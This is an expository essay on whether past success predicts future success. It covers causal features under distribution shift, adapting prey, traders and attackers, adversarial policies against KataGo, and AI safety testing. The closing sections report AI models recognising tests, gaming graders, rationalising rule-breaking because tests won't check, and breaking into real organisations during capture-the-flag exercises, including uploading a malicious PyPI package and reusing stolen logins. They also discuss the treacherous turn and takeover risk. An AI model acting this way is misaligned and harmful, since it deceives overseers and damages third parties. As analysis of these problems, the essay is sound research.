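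For the last column, Yao and colleagues treated overlapping spans of years as separate environments and looked for patterns that worked in all of them. This helped on two tasks and hurt on four. In predicting hospital deaths, all five methods of this general kind beat ordinary training, by 1 to 5 points. But the score for ordinary training had a standard deviation of 9 points across three runs, so the advantage could be due to chance.

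The age of the data also did not always predict its relevance. The satellite and hospital models did best on the years closest to their training data, as discounting would suggest, but the yearbook models did better on photographs from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

These results don't fully test retraining, because no model in the table received data from the later years. Yao and colleagues also tested models that learned from each new period and then predicted the next few, and most of their conclusions stayed the same. In the tests of random forests on eleven data streams, described earlier, a forest that kept receiving new data always beat one that stopped learning early. New data clearly help, but the discounting view's further claim that people should discard the old data is doubtful.

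### Models moved to new places and groups

Causal methods had already done poorly on images. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) trains models on several environments and tests them on one they have never seen. No method designed for this, including two based on causal ideas, consistently beat ordinary training. By contrast, *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that its own method beat ordinary training on almost all the datasets in a demanding benchmark, though most other methods did not.

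Those methods have to find stable patterns automatically. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt gave the causal approach a better chance by choosing the features by hand. They took 16 tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and used published research to sort the recorded facts about people by whether they cause the outcome. For diabetes, education and past smoking counted as causes. Obesity was only arguably a cause, because it can lead to diabetes but insulin treatment can also add weight. High blood pressure counted as an effect. They then trained models on the clear causes, on the clear and arguable causes together, and on all the recorded facts.

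The models that used all the available variables were the most accurate in all 16 tasks, both in the original environment and in the new one, allowing for sampling error. The causal view also gets little support from how much accuracy the models lost in the move. Models built on causes lost significantly more in seven tasks, and lost less only in predicting hospital deaths, where they did so by giving the more common answer. Giving these models data on the outcome's effects as well improved their accuracy in the new environment in all five tasks where such data existed.

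The causal model for hospital deaths had far less information to work with, because Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 7,491 features as clear causes. This made the comparison uneven, but anyone choosing a model faces the same limit, since a predictor cannot use causes that nobody recorded or recognised.

They suggest a reason that using all the features works so well. If a new town differs from the old one only in its mix of people, the kind of change Shimodaira studied, the best prediction for each kind of person stays the same. A model that learned those predictions well in the old town can apply them in the new one, whether or not the features it uses are causes.

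### Missing causes

In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) reply that many supposed causes in these tasks had no stable relationship with the outcome. Race and place of birth, for example, counted as causes of income, but their relationship with income differed considerably between environments. Many other features had hardly changed. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that Nastl and Hardt mislabelled some features or that unrecorded causes interfered.

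This explanation is plausible, but it makes the causal view harder to use. People who must check that a feature has stayed stable before trusting it are relying on its track record as well as on knowledge of causes. Real causes can also have different effects in different places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes improved teaching results in Tennessee but did much less in California.

An unrecorded cause can distort a prediction even when the recorded cause has the same effect everywhere. Suppose smoking adds 10 percentage points to the risk of an illness, raising it from 10 to 20 per cent among better-off people and from 30 to 40 per cent among poor people. Suppose also that 60 per cent of poor people smoke, compared with 20 per cent of better-off people, and that nobody records who is poor.

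| | Half the town is poor | A tenth of the town is poor |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people who smoke | 40% | 24% |
| Share of smokers who are poor | 75% | 25% |
| Illness among smokers | 35% | 25% |
| Illness in the whole town | 24% | 14% |

A model trained in the first town on smoking alone would predict 35 per cent for smokers in the second, where the true figure is 25 per cent. *When Shift Happens* (2025) points out that one hidden change can alter the features, the outcome and the relationship between them at once. A model that also used postcodes could estimate fairly well who was poor and correct for it, even though postcodes don't cause illness.

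Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues argue in *When Shifts Happen*, conference slides from 2026 on the same idea, that this is why features that are not causes help. They tested several kinds of model on Nastl and Hardt's groups of features. Boosted decision trees, a standard method for tables of data, fell in accuracy from 81.2 to 69.9 per cent in new environments when they used only the clear causes, and from 85.2 to 77.0 per cent when they used all the features. An ordinary neural network did slightly better in new environments with the clear and arguable causes (73.8 per cent) than with all the features (73.3 per cent), so more features are not always better.

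Models trained with invariant risk minimisation on all the features fell about 6 points, from 71.2 to 64.9 per cent accuracy. They lost less accuracy than the trees did, but were less accurate than the trees in both settings. A small loss alone is little reason to prefer a model, since a model that gives everyone the same answer may lose no accuracy.

### How large a change has to be

Medical researchers disagree about which features to use. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one approach that keeps both the causes and the effects of a disease, and another that keeps only the causes. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, give an example that shows when each is right. A disease score $Y$ has two causes, $X_1$ and $X_2$, and two symptoms,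 $X_3$ and $X_4$:

$$Y = X_1 + X_2 + U_Y, \qquad X_3 = Y + U_3, \qquad X_4 = Y + U_4.$$

Each $U$ is random noise with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. In a new population, both causes are higher by $t$ on average, and the first symptom is $t$ higher at any given level of disease. The second symptom still depends on the disease as it did before. Models trained on the old population then have the following average squared errors.

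| Features used | Error | No change | $t = 1$ | $t = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cause | $2 + t^2$ | 2 | 3 | 11 |
| Both causes | $1$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both causes and the stable symptom | $\frac{1}{2}$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Everything | $\frac{1}{3} + \frac{t^2}{9}$ | 0.33 | 0.44 | 1.33 |

The last formula holds because the full model averages three equally good estimates of $Y$, one from the causes together and one from each of the two symptoms. When one estimate is off by $t$, the average is off by $t/3$.

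Using everything is the best choice until $t$ reaches about 1.2, and it beats using the causes alone until $t$ is about 2.4. Since the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the causes alone do better only when the change is more than twice the size of ordinary random variation. With the causes alone, the error never rises above 1, but in normal conditions it is three times as large as it needs to be.

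Protection against large changes also requires knowing all the causes. A model that uses only one of them does worse than the full model however large the change is, which may partly explain why Nastl and Hardt's short lists of causes did so badly. Kostin and colleagues show that if the training populations in this example differed only in $X_1$, invariant causal prediction, the procedure that picked out rain as the cause of the river's rise, would correctly identify $X_1$ as a cause but leave out $X_2$.

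People can also combine causal knowledge with recent data. Kostin and colleagues use causal knowledge to draw up a short list of models trained on plentiful old data, each using features that might be stable. They then choose between the models by testing them on a small number of new cases. If all of those models do badly, they use a model trained only on the new cases.

The number of new cases needed to choose between two models is roughly proportional to $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference between their errors. The difference between the full model and the best one in the table is 0.83 when $t$ is 3 but only 0.02 when $t$ is 1.3, so choosing between them takes about forty times as many cases when $t$ is 1.3. Kostin and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this. However, when the difference is that small, choosing the wrong model adds little error.

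### A comparison that would decide between them

The prediction that only models built on causes will stay accurate has done worse so far. It failed in all 16 of Nastl and Hardt's tasks, and training methods based on it have rarely beaten ordinary training. The rival prediction did better, but the evidence supports only the modest claim that new data help. Favouring the most recent data was as likely to hurt as to help in *Wild-Time*, and ordinary training on all available data was the most dependable choice.

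However, these tests mostly involved moderate changes, where even in theory causes have little to offer. The two views differ most just after a large change, when there are few new results to learn from. A fair comparison would follow the same systems for years, through events such as a new treatment or a change of record-keeping software. Before each event, researchers would choose the causal features and publish their choice, so that nobody could relabel them afterwards. They would then give every method the same new cases as they arrived and measure accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 cases. The causal model should be more accurate at first if the causal view is right, but any such lead should be too small or too brief to matter if retraining is enough.

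Nastl and Hardt name two promising places to look, one of which is predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. In some well-known hospital records, pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others because doctors treated them more intensively. A model that learned this pattern would be accurate in the hospital but dangerous if used to decide which patients to send home.

### Situations that nobody foresaw

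Even that comparison would cover only changes that researchers had thought of. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that standard ways of training models leave out changes that nobody anticipated. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who in 1921 distinguished risks, to which people can attach probabilities, from uncertainties, to which they cannot. Before the wheel existed, for example, nobody could have estimated the chance of its invention, because that would have required the idea of a wheel.

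Lehman and colleagues concentrate on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to collect rewards. Its usual mathematics assumes that the model will work in the environment it trained in. It also gives later rewards less weight, multiplying them by a factor such as 0.99 for each step of delay. At that rate, a disaster 1,000 steps away counts for about 0.00004 of its full size. Many algorithms also mix old and new experience without recording which came first, so they cannot learn from how their environment has been changing.

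One response is to train a model on many different tasks so that it learns how to learn. Lehman and colleagues reply that this only moves the assumption up a level, because someone still has to choose the range of tasks. A model that has practised every kind of task in that range can succeed by recognising which kind it faces, without ever having to deal with a new kind.

Broader training data leave fewer situations new to a model. A language model trained on much of the internet has seen examples of most things people ask about. Lehman and colleagues accept that this may be enough for many everyday purposes, and they call the failures of the models of the time a moving target. Models have improved so much since they wrote in January 2025 that their examples of failure are weak evidence about current ones.

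Broad data can also help a model handle the unfamiliar, though the main example Lehman and colleagues use obscures this. They imagine a model that has learned to tell edible mushrooms from deadly ones by cap size and thickness. If an unfamiliar species had measurements like those of the edible ones, the model would classify it as edible, although the sensible response to an unknown mushroom is to leave it alone. But a language model has been trained on mushroom guides that give this advice. Lehman and colleagues grant that such models may absorb general knowledge about handling the unknown, but they leave open how reliably the models apply it.

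The answer has limits because data collected today cannot include events that have not happened yet. Someone can give a model a news report about a new event, but only after somebody has noticed the event. Lehman and colleagues describe another risk, which comes from wide use. If hundreds of driverless cars run the same software and meet the same strange weather, they may all fail on the same day.

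Lehman and colleagues recommend learning from evolution, which keeps producing varied organisms, and those that can't cope die out. They point to zebra mussels, which travelled from Europe to North America's Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the 1980s and thrived. This example is weaker evidence than it seems, because people notice the species that spread and seldom hear about those that died in the tanks. Evolution also produces robustness through enormous numbers of deaths, which no hospital could accept when choosing a diagnostic model. A hospital could get some of the benefit more safely by running several different models in the background, without acting on their output, and seeing which ones cope when something new turns up.

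## Do targets and opponents adapt? Hunted animals, markets, games and computer security

Leibniz offered no evidence for his claim that deer and hares get no craftier. Biologists have since measured how hunted animals respond to hunters. Other researchers have studied how traders respond to published research and how game-playing programs perform against opponents trained to beat them. In most of these cases, the targets or opponents responded to successful methods, some much faster than others. In computer security, many attackers still succeed with old methods.

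### Whales and harpoons

In the nineteenth century, American whalers in the North Pacific chased sperm whales in small rowing boats and threw harpoons by hand. Whitehead, Smith and Rendell, in *Adaptation of sperm whales to open-boat whalers*, used digitised logbooks to measure their success. The logbooks cover 77,749 days of searching, with sperm whales sighted on 2,405 of them. For each sighting day, Whitehead and colleagues calculated the time since the first recorded sighting within 1,000 km. The number of whales harpooned per sighting day fell by about 58 per cent, on a time scale of 2.4 years, and then levelled off. A shipowner who relied on the first results from a new region would have expected more than twice as many whales per sighting day as later crews harpooned.

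The first crews don't seem to have been much more skilled than later ones. Whitehead and colleagues compared how the same ships did in other oceans. Ships that reached a North Pacific region within four years of the first sighting had processed 0.80 whales per sighting day elsewhere, and ships that came five to nine years after it had processed 0.77.

The first crews might also have killed the easiest whales, or whales might have learned from their own encounters. Both explanations have the same weakness, which is that whales seldom met whalers. Whitehead and colleagues estimate from population figures that whalers sighted any given group about once in nine years. After $T$ years, the share of whales with first-hand experience would be

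$$1 - e^{-0.114\,T},$$

or only 24 per cent after 2.4 years.

Whales could have learned faster by copying each other. Sperm whales live in family units of about ten, and two units often travel together for a week or two. If an inexperienced unit follows the lead of an experienced one when boats approach, one experienced unit is enough for the whole group to escape. Under this assumption, the exponent roughly doubles, to $-0.237\,T$, and 43 per cent of groups would respond like experienced ones after 2.4 years. This model fits the logbooks best, and the data are about ten times more probable under it than under the model in which each unit learns only on its own.

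Odds of ten to one are good but not overwhelming evidence, and even the social model predicts too slow a fall, with a time scale of 4.2 years compared with 2.4 for the curve that best fits the data. Whitehead and colleagues suggest that units may have split up after meeting whalers and joined others, which would have spread the new behaviour faster. They also accept that a combination of the other explanations might produce a steep fall. A later review, *Integrating cultural dimensions in sperm whale (Physeter macrocephalus) conservation*, treats social learning as the likely cause.

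The whales had also been relying on what had worked before. They defend themselves against killer whales, their most serious earlier predator, by gathering in slow groups at the surface and fighting back, which often works. The same defence made them easy targets for men with harpoons. Whalers wrote that the whales began fleeing upwind, warning each other and attacking the boats, though giving up the old defence might have helped most.

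### Elk that grow old

There is evidence on deer, the animals Leibniz wrote about. *Learning from the mistakes of others* (Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce, 2017) tracked 49 female elk in western Canada with satellite collars for two to five years each. Hunters shot about a fifth of the females in the wider research programme, but earlier work had found that females over nine or ten years old were almost invulnerable to hunters.

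This could happen without any learning. If hunters shoot the bold elk first, the old ones will be cautious even if no elk changes its behaviour. To separate the two explanations, Thurfjell and colleagues compared statistical models that used an elk's age at capture, which stays fixed, with models that used its current age. They found that individual elk did change. Elk generally moved less as they aged and made more use of forest near roads. In the hunting season they also spent more time on rugged ground, especially when the hunters had bows. A bow hunter usually has to get within 40 metres, but a rifle hunter can shoot from 300, so rough terrain is better protection against bows.

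There is strong evidence that the elk changed their behaviour, but weaker evidence that hunters caused all of the change. Adding an age effect that was the same for every elk hardly improved the models, and it made those for terrain and forest worse. The models fitted far better when each elk could change in its own way, but these individual changes might reflect ageing or habit as well as experience of hunters. *Naivety dies with the calf*, a study of moose, comes closer to isolating the effect of experience. Females that had lost a calf to hunters chose different places during the next hunting season, and the calf's fate often explained the mother's behaviour better than her age did.

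Leibniz was therefore wrong if he meant that a deer cannot learn from being hunted, but he may have been right that deer as a whole were no craftier than before. What an elk learns is lost when it dies unless younger elk have copied it, so hunters can keep using the same methods on each new generation. An old elk's success at avoiding hunters also does not carry over to wolves. In Yellowstone, the female elk that hunters killed averaged 6.5 years old, and those that wolves killed averaged 13.9.

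### Elephants without tusks

A hunted population can also change without any animal learning. During Mozambique's civil war, from 1977 to 1992, armies on both sides killed elephants in Gorongosa National Park for their ivory. In *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants* (2021), Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues used old film and recent sightings to compare females before and after the war. The population fell from 2,542 in 1972 to 242 in 2000, and the share of females without tusks rose from 18.5 to 50.9 per cent. They estimate that tuskless females were about five times as likely to survive as tusked ones, and that chance alone would almost never produce such a rise in tusklessness.

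Tusklessness also passed to the next generation, and 33 per cent of females born after the war had no tusks. The family patterns suggest that a tuskless mother passes the trait to about half of her daughters, and that sons who inherit it die before birth. This would explain why nobody has recorded a tuskless male in the park. The trait should also become rarer with each generation once poaching stops, because tuskless mothers have about as many tusked daughters as tuskless ones.

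Selection took a fifteen-year war to produce this change in the elephants, and it could do so only because some females already lacked tusks in 1972. The whales changed in a small fraction of that time, less than a fifth of a generation, and a moose could change from one season to the next. However, selection works even when animals never survive an encounter. A tuskless elephant is no harder to find or shoot than any other, but a poacher has no reason to shoot it.

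### Trading rules after publication

Investors have a problem much like the whalers'. Researchers regularly publish papers showing that some fact about companies, such as a recent rise in the share price, has predicted which shares would do well. Anyone can then trade on the finding. The more people buy those shares, the higher their prices go and the less there is to gain.

In *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016), McLean and Pontiff examined 97 predictors of stock returns from 80 studies. For each one, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of shares it ranked highest and betting against the fifth it ranked lowest. Over the years the original studies covered, the average return was 0.58 per cent a month, or about 7 per cent a year.

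A fall after publication could have two causes. Researchers try many predictors and publish the ones that worked, so some published predictors will have been lucky. Luck should run out as soon as the original data end, whether or not anyone has read the paper. Traders' responses should come mainly after publication. On average, 56 months passed between the end of the data and publication, which let McLean and Pontiff measure the two effects separately:

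| Period | Fall in the average return |
|---|---|
| After the original data end, before publication | 26% |
| After publication | 58% |

McLean and Pontiff attribute at most 26 points of the 58 per cent fall in returns after publication to luck, because some traders may have learned of the predictor early. They attribute at least the other 32 points to publication. Trading had also become cheaper, which might have reduced returns anyway. To remove any such trend, they compared predictors only with others in the same month, and the fall after publication was still 53 per cent. Trading in the shares concerned also increased after publication, as did bets against the shares that the predictors ranked lowest.

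The timing of the decline is harder to explain. Returns held up for the first year after the original data ended and then dropped. Any returns due to luck should have disappeared at once, but predictors that have done well recently tend to keep doing well for a while, which may have kept returns up in the first year. Trading by people who had read the papers can't easily explain the drop after that year, because drafts appeared online an average of 44 months after the data ended. Returns did not fall further until the third year after publication. McLean and Pontiff warn that these yearly estimates are based on less data.

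The size of each effect also depends on which predictors are included. In an earlier draft with 82 predictors, McLean and Pontiff (2013) put the effect of luck at about 10 per cent and the total fall at 35 per cent. Later researchers have given luck a larger role. In 2018 Juhani Linnainmaa and Michael Roberts tested predictors based on company accounts in the decades before the original data began, as well as afterwards. Returns were lower in both periods, and traders in the earlier one can't have been responding to research that hadn't been published. In 2020 Kewei Hou, Chen Xue and Lu Zhang tested 452 predictors, giving less weight to very small companies, and 65 per cent failed the usual test of statistical significance. An investor should therefore expect a published rule to do much worse than its record, but it is less certain how much of the shortfall other investors cause.

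### A Go program and its attackers

In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones and capture groups of their opponent's stones by surrounding them. The program KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. A good record in Go seems like it should be trustworthy, because every opponent KataGo had faced was trying to beat it.

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes programs that researchers trained solely to beat KataGo, a Go program. Training them took less than 14 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo, and they won more than 97 per cent of games against it when it played at superhuman strength, yet amateurs could beat them. Most of their wins came from a cyclic attack, which exploits KataGo's poor judgement of groups of stones that form a ring. People easily learn to handle these groups. KataGo's thousands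 of victories had not revealed the problem because opponents who play normally hardly ever create such positions.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games from positions of this kind. This worked against the original attacker. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, a May 2023 version of KataGo won 94.1 per cent of 2,000 games against that attacker, even without looking ahead.

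In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired versions. They also tried two repairs of their own. In one, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In the other, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The 27 per cent result in the table comes from *Beyond the Board*, the research group's own summary. KataGo plays better when it searches more positions per move, and it is already superhuman at 64.

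| Version of KataGo | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, before repair | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Retrained | 65,536 | 27% |
| May 2024 | Retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Last of the nine | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | New | 512 | 81% |
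| After nine rounds | New | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

The version that had been through nine rounds could beat every attacker it had trained against, but this did not mean the weakness was cured. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 per cent as much computing as the program, beat it in four games out of five when the program searched 512 positions per move. All the attacks in the table are variations on the same ring, and the differences look slight to a person. KataGo apparently learned to stop each variation without learning what they had in common.

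The repairs did make KataGo harder to attack. Deeper search reduced the new attacker's wins to 4 per cent, and over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might still solve the problem.

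Their tests end with the version of May 2024. KataGo has since added support for transformers, but the transformer in the table was vulnerable too, so that change alone doesn't suggest the weakness is gone. KataGo can also lose to ordinary play when its opponent has a head start. In 2026 the leading professional Shin Jin-seo, given two stones, won two of three games against it, apparently without exploiting any such weakness.

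### Attackers who reuse old methods

Computer criminals have more to gain than Go researchers, and by 2026 they had capable AI to help them. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but exploited no new weaknesses. The AI agents used tools that a typical attacker already had, which suggests that new kinds of attack had not made old defences useless.

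Attackers also ignore most of the weaknesses they could use. Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reports that the security firm VulnCheck counted more than 100,000 newly recorded software flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. Researchers found most of them with the help of AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 per cent. According to *Les failles de sécurité détectées par l'IA ne s'avèrent pas plus faciles*, VulnCheck puts the share at 1.3 per cent both for flaws found by AI and for those found in other ways.

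These figures are good evidence that attackers often don't adapt, probably because they don't need to. Many organisations leave known flaws unrepaired for years, so an attacker can succeed with last year's methods.

If attackers keep exploiting 1.4 per cent of flaws and the number of flaws doubles, the number they exploit will double too. More attacks also mean more failures, even if every defence stays as reliable as before. A filter that misses 1 attack in 10,000 and receives 2,000 a year will miss about one every five years. If AI lets attackers send five times as many, the filter will miss about one a year.

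The evidence also covers only a short period, and investigators are more likely to recognise a familiar method than a new one. At the start of November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws, according to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Three weeks later the NCSC reported the rise in attacks. In December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), whose title suggests that the agency does not expect attackers' abilities to stay the same.

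### What makes a response likely

How much opponents adapt depends on what they stand to gain after the expense and risk of responding. McLean and Pontiff found that the predictors of stock returns with the highest original returns lost the most after publication. Luck could explain part of this, since the highest returns are often the luckiest. It is harder to attribute to luck their finding that returns held up better when a predictor relied on shares that were expensive or risky to trade. Investors who knew about these opportunities would still have found them hard to exploit.

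The other side also needs feedback, which means surviving a failure and being able to tell what caused it. The Go attackers had ideal conditions, because they could play a frozen copy of KataGo as often as they liked and losing did them no harm. A moose that loses a calf learns from that one loss and survives to use the lesson, but an elephant killed by a poacher learns nothing. What the other side learns also depends on the feedback. *Sperm whales habituate to research vessels engaged in photoidentification* reports that sperm whales off the Galápagos Islands became more tolerant of a boat that only took photographs. However, such a change can also occur because the shyer whales leave.

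How much adaptation matters depends on how fast it happens compared with how long someone plans to rely on the method. Whalers had perhaps two good years in a new region, enough for a single voyage but not for a company that built ships to work there for decades. A trader who acted on a new paper at once might have done well, but a pension fund that adopted the paper's rule five years later would have relied on a record that no longer applied.

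When opponents share knowledge, what one discovers about a method can reach others that have never encountered it. Whales could learn from companions, and traders from journals. Computer attackers now share ready-made AI hacking frameworks, so if one of them finds a new attack method, it could spread quickly. But shared knowledge can also keep a group from adapting. Southern resident killer whales learn from each other to prefer Chinook salmon, and they have kept that preference even though Chinook have become scarce, other prey is available and the whales' numbers have fallen.

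## Does good behaviour by AI systems in tests predict good behaviour later?

A company about to release an AI model may have thousands of test results in which the model refused to help with crimes, followed its instructions and admitted when it could not finish a task. The company wants to know whether the model will still behave this way once customers use it. The test results all come from one setting, and release usually changes that setting in several ways at once.

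### What changes after the tests

Developers replace their models every few months. A new model may share much of its training data with the old one, but it comes from a new training run, in which engineers often reward different behaviour. The old model's record is evidence about the new one only if something connects the two. The same is true of an e-mail filter whose maker installs a new version overnight.

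People also give models new tasks and powers. Suppose a shop uses a model for a year to answer customers' questions, then allows it to issue refunds. The model issued no improper refunds that year because it could not issue refunds at all. A million more conversations of the same kind would not show how it handles refunds, just as more CrowdStrike releases with a wildcard in the last field would not have exposed the fault.

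A model may also recognise when someone is testing it, which a bridge under a test load cannot do. A language model's training data can include descriptions of safety tests, and models sometimes write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test. If a model behaves differently in tests, even a large number of them won't show the testers how it behaves elsewhere.

These changes tend to happen together. People give a more capable successor more demanding work because of its ability, which can also make it better at spotting tests.

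Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) considers it significantly harder to find out whether a model will misbehave than to find out what it can do. Testers know that a model can break into a practice network once they have seen it do so, but if it passes up a thousand chances to break into other people's networks, they know only that it didn't try in those thousand situations.

### The case for doubt

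In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described how a good record could mislead everyone who relied on it. In his story, early driverless vehicles and military drones cause accidents, and engineers find that smarter versions cause fewer. After years, people conclude that smarter AI is safer. A team then builds a far more capable system, watches it behave well in a closed environment, and releases it.

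Bostrom argued that even a system whose goals conflict with its makers' would have a reason to behave well while it was weak, because otherwise they would shut it down or alter it. It would stop cooperating once they could no longer do either, a change he called the *treacherous turn*. Its earlier good behaviour, like that of the attacker who waits for a valuable target, is weak evidence about what it will do when it gets the chance.

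The turn does not have to involve deception. Bostrom imagines a system whose goal is to make its owner happy. At first the best way to do this is to be helpful, but if the system became much more capable, it might find that putting electrodes in the owner's brain works better. Its behaviour would then change even though its goal had stayed the same and it had never hidden anything.

Even if AI systems have no dangerous goals, findings about one model may not apply to the next. Researchers measure how often a model misbehaves or work out what parts of its network do, and developers then replace it. Some critics compare this research to counting white swans that evolve so fast that the first has become a new species before the observer reaches the last. Someone who counts ordinary swans in a park can generalise because the birds stay the same species throughout the count. These critics argue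 that safety findings go out of date, and will do so sooner as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

This is a good reason to discount old findings, but not to ignore them, because newer systems may still share traits with the ones that were tested. The value of an old finding depends on what developers have kept the same, which outsiders often don't know.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a more specific reason for doubt in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He worried that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). A model that has learned to help and one that has learned to satisfy graders will do equally well where graders can check the work but will differ where graders can't, and the record doesn't include those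 cases.

In *Driverless*, Wells (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, meaning that AI systems would pursue their own goals and nobody could stop them. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. For the next year alone, he put it at about 10 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Researchers can't check these estimates against past takeovers, but they can look for the mechanism behind the risk.

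Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, looked for similar behaviour in its own training runs, using software to flag cases in which a model acknowledged a rule and then argued its way around it. Late in the training of Claude Mythos 5, this happened in about 2 per cent of episodes, and in 42 per cent of those the model's excuse was that the tests would not check whether it had followed the rule. The rate had been 3.4 per cent early in training, so training did not seem to be strengthening the habit.

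Anthropic also trained a version of another model, Opus 4.8, to be more willing to cheat on its tasks. It then tested this version in a simplified simulation of a real incident in which OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The altered model attacked in 38 per cent of runs, while none of eight ordinary Claude models attacked. Training a model to be more willing to cheat can therefore also lead it to do much worse things, at least in a simulation.

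### The case for relying on past findings

Some findings about neural networks have also held for later kinds of network. In 2013 researchers discovered *adversarial examples*, inputs with small changes that cause a network to make mistakes. Developers later began to train networks on large general collections of data before teaching them particular tasks, and the resulting models could learn a new task from a few examples. Defenders of empirical research pointed out in 2022 that adversarial examples had persisted through both changes, and that training networks on them was still the main partial remedy. KataGo's trouble with rings of stones similarly persisted through several repairs and a new type of network.

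These defenders also argue that networks usually extend what they have learned in sensible ways, as long as their training data are varied and they are accurate on familiar cases. A model trained only on American street scenes might misread a French road sign, but it would probably ignore the words or treat the sign as the most similar American one rather than respond at random. If a network has only a few natural ways to handle new situations, and doing what people want is one of them, a modest amount of evidence might be enough for it to learn that one.

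Biology gives some reason to expect that findings from simple systems will hold for more complex ones. In the twentieth century, a group of researchers studied viruses that infect bacteria, although some biologists doubted that anything so simple would be informative. Their work helped to found molecular biology, and many of its findings also hold for people, who have trillions of cells.

However, those researchers already knew much about people and other complex organisms, which helped them judge what might carry over. An alien who had seen only bacteria might expect people to reproduce by splitting in two. AI researchers are closer to the alien's position when they try to predict the behaviour of models far more capable than any that exist.

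The examples also concern mechanisms and persistent weaknesses. A result such as "no misconduct in 500 tests" is different because it comes with no reason why it should hold for the next model. The defenders accept that findings carry over only when some mechanism makes them, and that people have to think about what might stop it. This is close to Norton's view of induction. They also accept that measurements would be unreliable if a much smarter AI deliberately distorted them. They hope to learn enough from earlier models to avoid ever building such a system. They agree with Bostrom about how little a record would show in the final case, but disagree about how much people can learn before then.

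Gradual deployment is one way to do that learning. Developers release a model with limited powers, study its mistakes, and fix them before extending its powers, much as confidence bootstrapping uses one failure-free period of driving to justify a longer one. If the ability to deceive people develops slowly, some early model should try to deceive people clumsily and get caught. This approach requires small steps and early failures that are both visible and survivable. Repairs must also address the cause of each failure, or the next model may fail in a slightly different way.

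### Break-ins during tests

Several incidents in 2026 gave both sides evidence. They happened during *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic found another case in August. The company had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

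In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 opened an account at PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from, and uploaded a package containing malicious code. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Mythos 5 used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that all this was a simulation.

Anthropic concluded in September that its pre-release tests had not warned of misconduct this serious. The tests had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed evidence about whether the environment was real. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found break-ins in six runs, or about one in 23,500. But when Anthropic built a simulated exercise with these conditions, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of 150 runs. That rate is probably higher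 than it would be in ordinary use, because the automated tester was trying to provoke misconduct. Even so, a system with a very low average failure rate can fail often in a rare situation.

Tests also did not reveal the importance of a change in training. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. The first version's training included some tasks that engineers had made impossible, and Anthropic rewarded it only if it accepted failure without trying to get around the obstacle. The second version's training left these tasks out. The second version scored slightly worse in conduct tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version. The company now thinks that leaving out the impossible tasks was a mistake and probably contributed to the model's unusually bad behaviour.

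An unreleased Anthropic model stopped its attack after recognising that its target was real. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes the company's remark in July that only the most recent of the models had done this, and its warning against drawing conclusions from three incidents. The warning was justified, because when Anthropic later replayed the same moment many times, the model backed away in only about one replay in eighteen, so the apparently good result was partly luck.

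### AISI's replay

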